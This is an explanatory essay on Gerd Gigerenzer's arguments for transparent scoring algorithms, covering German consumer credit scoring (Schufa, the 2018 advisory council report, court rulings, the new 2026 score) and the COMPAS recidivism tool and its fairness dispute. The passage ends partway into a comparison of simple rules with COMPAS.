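# Gerd Gigerenzer on transparent algorithms in credit scoring, policing and criminal justice

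## What Gigerenzer asks of algorithms, and the reasons given

Gerd Gigerenzer is a German psychologist who has spent about fifty years studying how people make decisions with limited time and information. He directs the Harding Center for Risk Literacy at the University of Potsdam and is best known for his work on heuristics, rules of thumb that help people make good decisions while ignoring much of the available information. From 2013 to 2018 he sat on the German Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen, SVRV), which advises the federal ministry responsible for consumer protection. He and the economist Gert G. Wagner led the work on the council's 2018 report on consumer scoring.

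That report defines a score as a number assigned to a person in order to predict or steer their behaviour. Banks, landlords and online shops use scores to judge whether a customer will pay, and some insurers use them to reward careful driving or exercise. Courts in the United States use them to assess whether a defendant is likely to offend again. An algorithm, a fixed procedure that a computer usually carries out, calculates the score. Gigerenzer objects that the people who bear the consequences often cannot find out how their score is calculated, though he does not object to scores as such. He makes this argument in articles with colleagues and in the book *Klick* (2021), published in English as *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022).

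### Full disclosure

In *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz* ("A scored society needs transparency"), Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner (2018) call on legislators to make score providers tell consumers every feature that enters the score and the weight of each, in a form that is easy to find and understand. A feature is a piece of information about the person, such as age or unpaid bills, and its weight is how much it counts. Under their proposal, providers may keep secret the source code and organisational details that consumers do not need. Most members of the council would have accepted disclosure of only the "essential" features.

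Gigerenzer demands transparency for scores that people cannot avoid. In pages from *Klick* reprinted in the German computing journal FIfF-Kommunikation (2022), he lists credit and health scores, forecasts of reoffending and predictive policing. He exempts video games and dating algorithms because people choose to use them.

Gigerenzer holds up some old scoring systems as models of transparency: school grades, the points that German drivers collect for traffic offences, and the Elo ratings of chess players. Gigerenzer and colleagues think people accept these systems because they are fully open, even if people still argue about a particular grade. A driver can look up how many points each offence carries and add them up. A chess rating changes after each game by K × (result − expected result), where K is a fixed number, the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the expected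 result depends on the gap between the two players' ratings. Few players calculate this in their heads, but any of them can check it. A score can therefore involve mathematics and still be transparent, provided that the rule is public and the person being scored can see the inputs and recompute the result.

*Klick* also describes a modern score that meets the standard. A device in the car reports four kinds of event to the insurer. Harsh acceleration or braking has a weight of 40, prolonged speeding 30, driving between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. 20, and city driving 10.

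The opposite of a transparent algorithm is a black box, an algorithm whose workings the people it affects cannot see, because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex to follow. Disclosure removes the secrecy but does little about the complexity, for which Gigerenzer recommends simple rules, by which he means decision procedures that use few features and that a person can apply and check by hand.

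### Hits and false alarms

Any score that predicts behaviour flags some people wrongly and misses others it should have flagged. In an invented example, a lender scores 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would fail to repay, and flags 170 applicants as bad risks.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 hits | 90 false alarms | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 misses | 810 correctly cleared | 830 |
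| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the algorithm flags anyway, here 90 out of 900, or 10 per cent. The base rate is how common the outcome is in the group, also 10 per cent. Fewer than half of the flagged applicants (80 of 170) would have defaulted, even though the hit rate and false positive rate both look respectable. With the same algorithm and a base rate of 1 per cent, there would be about 8 hits and 99 false alarms, which is the problem with screening whole crowds for a few offenders.

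Gigerenzer and colleagues want an independent body to publish such figures for credit scores, both for the whole population and for relevant groups within it. In some fields, nobody can collect all of them. Katsikopoulos and Canellas point out in *Decoding human behavior with big data* (2022) that a court deciding on bail learns of its misses when a released suspect commits a crime, but it cannot learn whether a jailed suspect would have stayed out of trouble. Similarly, a lender usually cannot learn whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan.

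### Errors and unfair treatment

The first reason for disclosure is that people can contest only the mistakes they can see. Gigerenzer, Wagner and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbraucher-Scoring* that some drivers lost points with a motor insurer for speeding although they had kept to the limit, because the insurer's map still showed the lower limit for a building site that had since gone. Drivers who know that speeding counts, and how heavily, have some chance of tracing a bad score to such an error and disputing it, which they could not do if they saw only the final number.

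Gigerenzer and colleagues next discuss unfair treatment, citing the life and health insurers that used to charge men and women different premiums. Everyone knew that premiums depended on sex, so people could argue about whether they should, and in 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the practice. Insurers have since moved to unisex tariffs.

Discrimination can be shown even where an algorithm's features are not public, and the same chapter gives an example. An outsider can systematically test a rental-scoring algorithm without knowing how it works, and find out whether it marks down certain groups. A landlord who silently discriminates in a three-flat house is much harder to catch, because so few lettings leave no statistics to examine. Even a closed algorithm may therefore be easier to hold to account for discrimination than a person. Disclosing the features also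 lets the scored person raise the matter without waiting for someone to test the algorithm.

### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms do best where the future resembles the past and lose their advantage where it does not. The principle bears on whether secrecy and complexity can be justified, since they might be if they produced much better predictions. His standard examples of stability are chess and Go, whose rules never change. In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, he contrasts these with human behaviour and names reoffending and predictive policing as cases where algorithms do poorly. Forbes (2024), in a review of *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, quotes the book's conclusion: "under uncertainty, transparent algorithms are often as accurate as black-box algorithms".

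A simple rule can do better than a complex model because it has little or nothing to estimate from past data. A complex model has many quantities to estimate, each with some error, and in a changing world it also picks up patterns that will not return. The simple rule is cruder and so errs in a systematic way, which statisticians call bias. Gigerenzer illustrates the difference in estimation with the economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for a method of spreading money optimally over investments. For N investments, the method needs N expected returns, N variances and N(N − 1)/2 covariances, which comes to 1,325 estimates for 50 investments. For his own retirement, Markowitz divided his money equally, which requires no estimates. The simple rule does better when it avoids more estimation error than it adds in bias, which depends on how much data there is and how fast the world is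 changing.

Gigerenzer's favourite example is Google's attempt to predict flu-related visits to the doctor. Google's engineers went through 50 million search terms, tried 450 million models, and settled on 45 terms. When swine flu arrived in the summer of 2009, the algorithm missed it because it had learned that flu comes in winter. Google made the model more complicated, without success. Gigerenzer and colleagues later tested a rule that uses only the most recent number of visits and predicts the same number for next week. This rule did better than Google's algorithm over the eight years of Google's predictions.

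Single cases prove little, however, because an author can choose ones that support the argument. *Klick* also praises the historian Allan Lichtman's "keys to the White House", thirteen yes-or-no statements about the state of the country and the governing party. If six or more are false, the keys predict that the challenger will win. The count predicted a win for Donald Trump in 2016, when most polls did not, but Lichtman had designed it to predict the popular vote, which Trump lost. In 2024 Lichtman's count predicted a win for Kamala Harris, and Trump won.

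Katsikopoulos and Canellas report a broader and more telling comparison, which tested two kinds of simple rule against CART, a standard statistical method that grows decision trees from data. The test covered 64 classification tasks, which ranged from 95 to 32,561 cases and from 3 to 1,418 features. One kind of rule was the fast-and-frugal tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, each of which can lead to a decision. The other was tallying, which counts the reasons for and against and weights them equally. The simple rules misclassified 20.9 per cent of cases on average, and CART 20.4 per cent. CART tended to do better on easy tasks, where errors were few, and the simple rules on hard ones.

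That is good evidence that simple rules lose little accuracy, but weaker evidence about black boxes. CART's inventors meant it to be transparent, and a person can read the small trees it produces. The test therefore compares simple rules with somewhat more complex ones, and leaves out the large neural networks that critics of black boxes usually have in mind. A contest described in Forbes is more relevant to black boxes. Its organisers asked for explainable models of loan default, and a team from Duke University entered a transparent tool that at least matched the other entries in accuracy. These results are consistent with Gigerenzer's word "often", but they don't establish the stronger claim that complex models *never* beat simple rules where people are involved.

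### Objections

When Gigerenzer and others from the council discussed full disclosure with credit agencies, the agencies answered that their algorithms were trade secrets. German law supported them, as the Federal Court of Justice in 2014 treated the score formula and the weights of its elements as protected business secrets (Blasek, 2025). Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that competitors could not copy the method because the source code would stay private. In addition, according to the 2019 chapter, much of an agency's advantage lies in delivering a score within seconds.

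The point about delivery is fair, but the one about source code is weak. When a score is a weighted sum, publishing the features and weights reveals the formula. The 2019 chapter concedes that rivals can adopt a method once they know its details, and the 2018 article makes a similar point against the council's majority, arguing that an agency that published all its "essential" features would also have given up its secret. *Klick* answers more candidly that the proposal is meant to change the law and put people's rights before profit on this point. Gigerenzer adds that motor and health insurers already publish their scoring rules and do not seem to have suffered. But credit agencies, unlike insurers, sell the score itself, so they may have more to lose.

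Another worry is that people who know the features will "game" the score by changing their behaviour to raise it. Gigerenzer replies that this is often the purpose. If someone pays bills on time or exercises more because a score rewards it, everybody gains. Wagner (2021) observes in *Scoring ist nicht neu, sondern uralt* that people can influence a credit score only if it is transparent. Gaming does harm where the score relies on a proxy, a feature that stands in for what one wants to measure without causing it. If a health insurer awards points for joining a gym, for example, some people will join and never go, so the remedy is to reward the exercise itself.

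This reply places a heavier burden on providers than it seems to. Predictive scores use whatever correlates with the outcome, and much of that is not causal. In Gigerenzer's own example, a consumer learns that having too many credit cards is lowering their score and gives some up. Cancelling a card does not obviously make anyone more likely to repay a loan, so the score may improve while the risk stays the same. After disclosure, the agency would have to drop the feature or let it lose predictive value, and either way its scores might become less accurate. Gigerenzer and colleagues themselves recognise an exception for fraud-detection scores, which are not supposed to help fraudsters adapt.

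The stable-world principle is the main answer to the objection that transparent algorithms are less accurate. The objection still has some force when an algorithm makes many decisions, because the average gap in the 64-task comparison, half a percentage point, amounts to 5,000 extra errors per million decisions. The agencies also argued that nobody can make deep neural networks transparent. Gigerenzer agrees but replies that commercial scoring rarely if ever uses them. His reply describes the market around 2020 and does not hold for any provider that switches to such networks.

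The hardest objection is that disclosure alone often fails to inform. Internet users routinely agree to terms they have not read, and such uninformed consent is one of Gigerenzer's own themes. Gigerenzer and colleagues also admit that credit agencies use logistic regression, whose calculations lay people cannot follow and even some specialists find unintuitive. The method adds up the weighted features to a sum z and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A weight of 0.69 on a feature doubles the *odds* of default, which raises a 2 per cent risk to about 4 per cent and a 40 per cent risk to about 57 per cent. A consumer who sees 0.69 on a list of weights therefore learns very little about how the feature affects their risk.

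The second part of Gigerenzer's demand, that the information be understandable, is therefore essential. The 2019 chapter argues that the average consumer should be able to understand a score, and that if it is too complex for that, consumer organisations and other non-governmental bodies must at least be able to. Rebitschek (2021) draws a comparison with medicine, where informed consent requires that patients know the possible benefits and harms of a treatment, and where written information helps them weigh these. By that standard, someone would also have to check whether people can use a published list of weights.

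### A test interface

In another proposal, published in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in June 2018, Gigerenzer, Wagner and the machine-learning researcher Klaus-Robert Müller argued that the law should require providers to open an interface where outsiders can enter sample cases and see the scores. A tester might enter two applicants who differ only in their address. If the scores differ, the address affects them, and the size of the difference shows by how much. Gigerenzer and his colleagues compare this to the work of Stiftung Warentest, the German product-testing foundation, which runs a coffee grinder under everyday conditions as well as inspecting its parts.

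Others have supported the idea. The German Informatics Society, in a study for the council, recommended a legal right to carry out such tests, and Martini (2019), in *Kontrollsystem für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, includes an interface for tests and outside checks among the means of public supervision. Without such an interface, outsiders have to rely on whatever information they can get. Krafft and Zweig, in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, use forecasts of reoffending and a data-donation project on the 2017 German election to show what the public can learn about a black box from outside, and the limits of that approach.

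Gigerenzer and colleagues think that in some cases it would make no difference whether a provider disclosed its algorithm or outsiders tested it thoroughly. If the algorithm is a plain weighted sum of 20 features, for example, testers can work out every weight from one base case and 20 variations that each change a single feature. A test interface therefore protects trade secrets badly, and the 2018 article accepts that more thorough testing of a black box reveals more about it. The work grows quickly if features interact, as when unpaid bills count more for the young than for the old. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations, so testers have to sample.

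Testing with sample cases can largely replace disclosure when the suspicion concerns a whole group, but it does little for an individual with a puzzling score. Sample cases show what score a given set of data produces, but they cannot show that the data held on a particular person are wrong, as with the drivers and the vanished building site. They also don't show whether the score predicts well, because that requires knowing who actually defaulted. And testers must know what the features are before they can vary them.

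### Explaining black boxes afterwards

Many people who work on these systems would ask for less than Gigerenzer does. They would let a provider use a model that nobody can fully follow, as long as competent auditors examine it and each person receives an explanation of their own result. This keeps any accuracy gained from complexity and avoids giving the public a list of weights that few would read. Gigerenzer and colleagues partly agree. In their 2019 chapter, they write that an algorithmic system is transparent when it can explain its results to users, and that people need not understand it completely.

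The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril has recently argued the opposing case, and Guillaud (2026) quotes him at length in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*. Kayser-Bril draws on a dilemma that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin posed in 2019. If the explanations of a black box are always right, it is no longer a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, nobody can rely on them. He adds that some specialists, unable to resolve this dilemma, now study how to make users *trust* black boxes instead.

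The dilemma is a little too simple, because an explanation can be true even if no one understands the model as a whole. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the loan would have been approved with one fewer unpaid bill. An auditor can check that statement by running the model again with the bill removed. But the statement describes only one change that would have led to a different result and leaves out the others, including features the bank might prefer not to mention. The applicant must also trust whoever chose the explanation, which would not be necessary with full disclosure. Kayser-Bril suggests that legislators could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. The obstacle, he says, is that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that anyone can apply in their head.

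## Credit scores and the 2018 report on consumer scoring

Schufa is Germany's best-known credit agency. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, it gathers data from more than 10,000 companies, including banks, mobile phone providers and utilities. It uses these data to calculate a score that predicts whether a person will pay. Someone with a poor score can be refused a loan or a flat, and an online shop may offer them only payment in advance. In 2018 Schufa was calculating about 144 million scores a year.

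For a long time, Schufa gave consumers who asked for their score a "basic score" that companies did not see, and gave companies a different one, according to the trade association BIIA.

In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in a case brought by a consumer who wanted to know how Schufa had calculated her score. According to the SVRV advisory council's report *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring* (2018), the court held that Schufa had to name the kinds of personal data it used but could keep its method secret, including the weights. A consumer could therefore discover a wrongly recorded debt and have it removed, but could not learn how much that debt had lowered the score.

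Opposition members of parliament later proposed a law that would have given consumers the weights as well, but it did not pass. In February 2018, the non-profits Open Knowledge Foundation and AlgorithmWatch tried to reconstruct the formula by collecting people's scores and personal details. Schufa called the campaign misleading.

### The council's two surveys

The consumer ministry set up the advisory council in November 2014, although Gigerenzer's 2018 article with Rebitschek and Wagner dates his membership from 2013. In 2018 the council had nine members, mostly professors, but also a supermarket executive and a manager from a consumer advice centre. The council's report covers credit scores, motor insurance and health insurance. Little was known about any of them, so the council commissioned a survey of the public and surveyed companies itself.

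For the first survey, the research institute infas interviewed 2,215 people aged 16 to 94 by telephone between February and April 2018. Interviewers named seven features and asked whether established credit agencies use them.

| Feature | People who thought agencies use it | Do most agencies use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current loans | 82% | Yes |
| Past payment behaviour | 78% | Yes |
| Age | 71% | Yes |
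| Occupation | 66% | No |
| Wealth | 64% | No |
| Nationality | 51% | No |
| Behaviour on social networks | 30% | No |

The high figures for the first three features are weak evidence of knowledge, because someone who answered yes every time would have got all three right. About two in three people wrongly believed that occupation and wealth count. Formal education made no relevant difference. Only 21 per cent had looked up their Schufa score in the previous five years.

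In the second survey, the council wrote to the five credit agencies in the industry's association that score private individuals. Schufa, Creditreform Boniversum and Infoscore answered. Sixty-two of 153 health insurers replied (41 per cent). The council also identified 15 motor insurance tariffs that use driving data and received answers about ten, including a trial that had ended.

None of the credit agencies publishes a complete list of its features. One said it uses at least eight and another at least 25, and they treated the weights as a trade secret. Two agencies reported Gini coefficients, one of 0.60 to 0.75 and the other of 0.60 to 0.80. The coefficient measures how well a score separates people who default from people who pay, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. A score with a coefficient of 0.60 correctly ranks a randomly chosen defaulter and a randomly chosen reliable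 payer in (1 + 0.60)/2, or 80 per cent, of cases. These figures are respectable, but they do not show whether the scores work equally well for women and men, or for young and old. One agency replied that mathematical procedures do not discriminate. The SVRV rejected this because a permitted feature can correlate with sex or nationality.

Insurers were more open about what earns points, so the points can be compared with medical evidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that all 45 health bonus programmes in the study rewarded cancer screening, while only eight rewarded not smoking. They say heavy smoking takes up to ten years off a person's life, whereas screening adds a few days at best. Openness let critics find this fault but had not led the insurers to correct it. When asked how they set the points, insurers most often mentioned effort and simplicity.

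### Scores based on address

When Schufa has no other information about someone, it may use their address instead. The company calls such cases rare exceptions, making up 0.3 per cent of its scores. Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated that 0.3 per cent of 144.1 million scores a year is about 430,000. They suspect that people who have just moved are often affected. Someone who orders an internet connection for a new home before registering the move may end up with a second, empty file.

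The figure of 430,000 is a lot of exceptions, even though it counts calculations and one person may appear in it several times. The authors note that about 9 per cent of the population moves each year, but this shows only that enough people move to account for the number.

Other agencies rely more heavily on addresses. The SVRV explains that most lack Schufa's detailed loan data and often infer a person's payment habits from those of the neighbours, for example from the number of debt collection cases in the same building. German law forbids scores based on address alone, but in 2017 a Hamburg court found that the agency Bürgel had produced such a score.

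Statisticians call this kind of inference from a group to an individual the ecological fallacy. A lender can accept it if the predictions are right on average. But a reliable payer whose neighbours often default gets a worse score because of them, and can avoid this only by moving.

### One applicant's score

An invented example shows what an applicant could learn from the weights. The council illustrates logistic regression, the agencies' usual method, with three features: the number of current accounts (X₁), the amount of outstanding loans (X₂) and the address (X₃). The probability of default depends on the weighted sum

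z = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃,

where β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the weights and β₀ sets the starting level. Suppose that β₀ is −4, each account adds 0.3, each €1,000 of loans adds 0.05, and an address in a street with many defaults adds 0.8. An applicant with two accounts, €10,000 of loans and such an address gets −4 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.8 = −2.1, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a default risk of 10.9 per cent.

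| Applicant's situation | Sum | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| As described | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| One account fewer | −2.4 | 8.3% |
| No loans | −2.6 | 6.9% |
| Street with few defaults | −2.9 | 5.2% |

Under the 2014 ruling, the applicant would learn only that the agency uses data on accounts, loans and address. An applicant who also saw the weights would learn that the address counts against them more than all the loans together. It counts as much as another €16,000 of debt, since 0.8 divided by 0.05 is 16. The applicant could then object to the use of the address or check whether the agency had the right one.

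Most people would miss this in a bare list of weights, because the 0.05 for loans looks negligible beside the 0.3 for accounts unless they notice that the 0.05 applies to every thousand euros. The table is easier to use, and the council recommended that providers show consumers examples of this kind and test whether people understand them.

The weights themselves can also mislead. If people with many accounts also tend to have large debts, the two effects are hard to separate in a regression, and a weight can come out with the wrong sign. The applicant would then know exactly how the agency calculates the score but would draw the wrong conclusion about what makes a borrower risky.

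### Eight recommendations and a split

The council made eight recommendations. It wanted scores that the average consumer can understand, and better public education about scoring. Consumers should be able to find out how scores differ between protected groups, and consumer associations should be able to sue over discrimination. People who do not want an insurer to monitor their driving or health should have an alternative without substantial disadvantages. Providers of important scores should prove to supervisors that the scores are accurate, and keep their data correct and up to date. Supervisors should get more statisticians and computer scientists, and support from a new digital agency. Germany should also prepare to prevent "super-scores", which combine data from many areas of life.

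The members disagreed about the first recommendation. The majority wanted providers to disclose the "essential" features and, if possible, their weights, as long as this did not violate trade secrets. A minority wanted full disclosure. The council's report does not name the members of the minority, but Gigerenzer and Wagner present the demand for full disclosure as their own in their article. They expected constant disputes about which features are essential. The majority wanted consumer organisations to help decide this, which would not prevent the disputes.

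The condition about trade secrets weakens the majority's proposal even more than the word "essential" does. The Federal Court of Justice had already accepted that the weights were a trade secret, so an agency could comply with the proposal without disclosing any of them.

Both sides wanted supervisors to see everything, and the credit agencies' main reply to their critics is that supervisors already do. Schufa said that its method was already transparent to the authorities, and all three agencies in the survey said they had shown theirs to the data protection authorities. But according to research by the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk in 2018, the authorities relied largely on expert reports that the agencies had commissioned and paid for. A spokesman for the authority in North Rhine-Westphalia said it lacked the expertise to do more than check whether these reports were plausible. The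 authority in Hesse, which supervises Schufa, saw no problem because it could commission its own report, though it had never found this necessary.

Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this practice with the one before the financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the firms that rated their products. The comparison is harsh, but it shows the weakness in the agencies' reply, because disclosure to a supervisor can replace disclosure to the public only if the supervisor can check the score independently.

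### The super-score

The council's example of a super-score was China. It wrote that the Chinese government planned to give every citizen a score for financial, legal, social and political trustworthiness by 2020, and that people with low scores would lose access to fast trains or the best schools. In Germany, Gigerenzer and colleagues worried about a commercial version that people would join voluntarily in return for discounts and convenience. They saw no danger of a state system there.

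The telephone survey offers some support for this worry. When the interviewers described a cheaper tariff that combined driving and health data, 24 to 31 per cent of people could imagine using it, depending on which kind of insurance came first. Only 9 per cent accepted a full social credit system. In an earlier pilot study, researchers showed 91 people in a Berlin cinema an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which everyone constantly rates everyone else. The share who rejected a score for citizens rose from 92 per cent before the episode to 96 per cent afterwards.

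All the companies surveyed said they did not want to use data from other areas of life. But the credit agencies were watching foreign experiments with social media data, and one saw considerable potential in them. China did not give every citizen a single national score by 2020.

Gigerenzer and colleagues would not accept a super-score even if it were fully transparent, because it would give its owner control over people's lives. Publishing the weights could even increase that control, since people would know exactly how to behave to get a good score.

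### The courts and the legislators

No legislature has adopted full disclosure, but the European Court of Justice has strengthened consumers' rights. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, it ruled that Schufa's calculation of a score counts as an automated decision if a company's choice to sign a contract depends heavily on that score. Schufa could therefore no longer argue that only the bank or shop makes a decision. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, takes the ruling to mean that people have a right to know how their score came about. But the right depends on how much the score influenced the company's choice, and vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, points out that there is still no general definition of how much influence is enough.

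In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or authority, which weighs the competing interests.

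This ruling requires an understandable explanation, which goes further than a bare list of weights. But it gives consumers no general right to see every feature and weight. They must also ask for the explanation, whereas Gigerenzer wants the information to be easy for everyone to find.

The German government drafted new rules on credit scoring meant to strengthen consumers' rights, and the Bundestag first debated them in May 2024. The bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed that November.

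The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Most of the resulting information goes to supervisors and to the companies that use the system, although people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lawyers disagree about whether ordinary logistic regression counts as AI under the Act. If it does not, the duties will not apply to many conventional credit scores.

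### Schufa's new score

Schufa came much closer to full disclosure in March 2026, when it introduced a new score originally planned for late 2025. IamExpat gives the launch date as 16 March, while BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* gives 17 March. The new score uses twelve criteria, down from 250. Each criterion earns points (Biallo, 2026), and the scale runs from 100 to 999, according to Particle.news' *Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access*. Schufa says that age, origin, sex and name do not affect the score.

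Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that consumers can see the criteria and even calculate the score themselves. This is essentially what Gigerenzer and Wagner had asked for, and adding up points is much easier than using the logistic formula. The new method also removes one unfair effect of the old one. The law firm PwC Legal notes that several enquiries within 28 days now count as one, so comparing offers no longer damages a person's score.

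The new score's main limitation is that most companies have not yet adopted it. Schufa reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* (2026) that about 25 per cent of its former industry-score customers use the new score, and that only eight of its 100 largest score customers do. It expects about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to use it by the end of 2026. The rest still use older, industry-specific scores, so a consumer can check the new score point by point and still lose a contract because of an older one.

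The new score has also drawn complaints. vzbv (2026) describes people whose rating fell from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances had not changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints do not show how common such cases are. The points explain the new rating, but without the old weights, which Schufa has not disclosed, nobody can work out why the old rating was higher. Many people may never check either rating. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood how it works.

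In 2018, Gigerenzer and colleagues thought it unlikely that agencies would ever use modern AI to calculate creditworthiness, because it did no better at this than conventional statistics. Schufa's new score, which adds up points for twelve features, fits that forecast. The forecast has held up less well in the United States, where lenders such as Upstart base credit decisions on machine learning. Gigerenzer and colleagues also wrote that German agencies used only logistic regression, but one of the three agencies in the council's own survey had also ticked decision trees and neural networks. It did not say whether it used them for live scores or only in tests.

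## COMPAS and the prediction of reoffending

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that helps American judges and parole boards estimate whether a person will commit another crime. Northpointe, which renamed itself Equivant in 2017, developed it in 1998. According to Mölders (2021), in *Legal Algorithms and Solutionism*, the program uses answers to 137 questions, drawn from criminal records and interviews by probation officers. The questions listed in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but none is about race.

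The best-known COMPAS scores predict reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending. They run from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Judges may consult them when deciding on bail or a sentence, and parole boards when deciding on early release.

Gigerenzer counts such tools among the black boxes. According to a summary by the bookseller Parnassus Books, *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* explains how judges and police increasingly rely on nontransparent algorithms to predict who will reoffend or fail to appear in court. The advisory council's 2018 report cites COMPAS and Google's flu predictions as complex algorithms that simple rules outperformed.

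### State v. Loomis

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and referred to his high COMPAS scores. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose calculation the company kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 2016 because judges were free to disregard the score, but it required a written warning in every pre-sentence report that contains one. The warning must state that the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

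Like the German consumer who sued Schufa, Loomis could check his data but could not learn how much each item counted.

The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, finds it ironic that the court relied on the judge's discretion when the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. For example, the score ignores whether a defendant has just entered a drug treatment programme. A judge who does not know how many points the defendant got for age or past offences can hardly tell how far the programme should offset those points. The judge may also count a long record against someone whose score already reflects it.

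### The ProPublica dispute

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The journalists compared each person's COMPAS score with police records for the following two years, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 44.9 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had missed 28.0 per cent of black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

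Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same risk for everyone. Among the defendants whom COMPAS flagged, the share who reoffended, called the score's precision, was about the same in both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right because the base rates differed. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica's error rates give the following numbers for 1,000 defendants in each group.

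| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 510 | 390 |
| of whom flagged (hits) | 367 | 204 |
| Did not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| of whom flagged (false alarms) | 220 | 143 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS's flags have similar precision for black and white defendants, slightly higher for black defendants. But among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged.

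Chouldechova links these quantities in an equation, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × hit rate

This gives a false positive rate of 1.04 × 0.60 × 0.72 = 0.45 for black defendants and 0.64 × 0.70 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. The first factor depends only on the base rate, and it is 1.6 times as large for black defendants. Even if a score had a precision and a hit rate of 60 per cent in both groups, its false positive rates would be 42 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. The designers could equalise these rates while keeping precision equal only if the score missed a far larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

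The same conflict arises in other scoring systems, and the SVRV worked through an example for credit. It imagined two groups of borrowers, with default rates of 5 and 0.5 per cent, and a score that correctly classifies 90 per cent of the defaulters and 90 per cent of the reliable payers in each. The error rates are equal, but the precision, the share of predicted defaulters who actually default, is 32 per cent in the first group and less than 5 per cent in the second. The council concluded that society has to agree on which kind of fairness should come first, since this cannot be decided mathematically.

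### What disclosure would settle

Publishing the weights of COMPAS would not end this dispute, because a defendant could calculate a score by hand and still belong to the group with more false alarms. A model with only two features, tested on the same data, had false positive rates of 45.6 per cent for black defendants and 25.3 per cent for white defendants. ProPublica found the imbalance without the formula, by comparing the scores with a record of what happened afterwards. Gigerenzer's separate demand for published error rates, broken down by group, therefore matters more here than the list of weights.

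Knowing the weights would help explain the source of the imbalance. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which the violence score falls linearly with age, but Rudin and colleagues found a curve in the Florida data. They argue that ProPublica got age wrong and therefore blamed race for differences that age and criminal history could explain. Northpointe answered that the equation was only an informal description. Researchers therefore had to reconstruct a formula that the company could have published.

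*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) goes further and says that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". That is a fair comment on ProPublica's conclusion about racial bias, but other researchers have reproduced the error rates it reported almost exactly.

Disclosure cannot correct flaws in the data either. "Reoffending" in Broward means a new arrest, so the records leave out people who reoffended without being caught. In *Data, Algorithms, Fairness, and Justice*, Moore points out that people of colour are more likely to be arrested, which makes past arrests a proxy correlated with race. Some of the gap between the base rates may therefore reflect policing.

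### Do simple rules predict better?

The two-feature model comes from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), whose results Moore reproduces. They first recruited 400 people online, with no particular knowledge of criminal justice, and showed each one short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, including their sex, age, current charge and previous offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Dressel and Farid then built statistical models, the smallest of which used only age and the number of previous convictions.

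| Who or what predicted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
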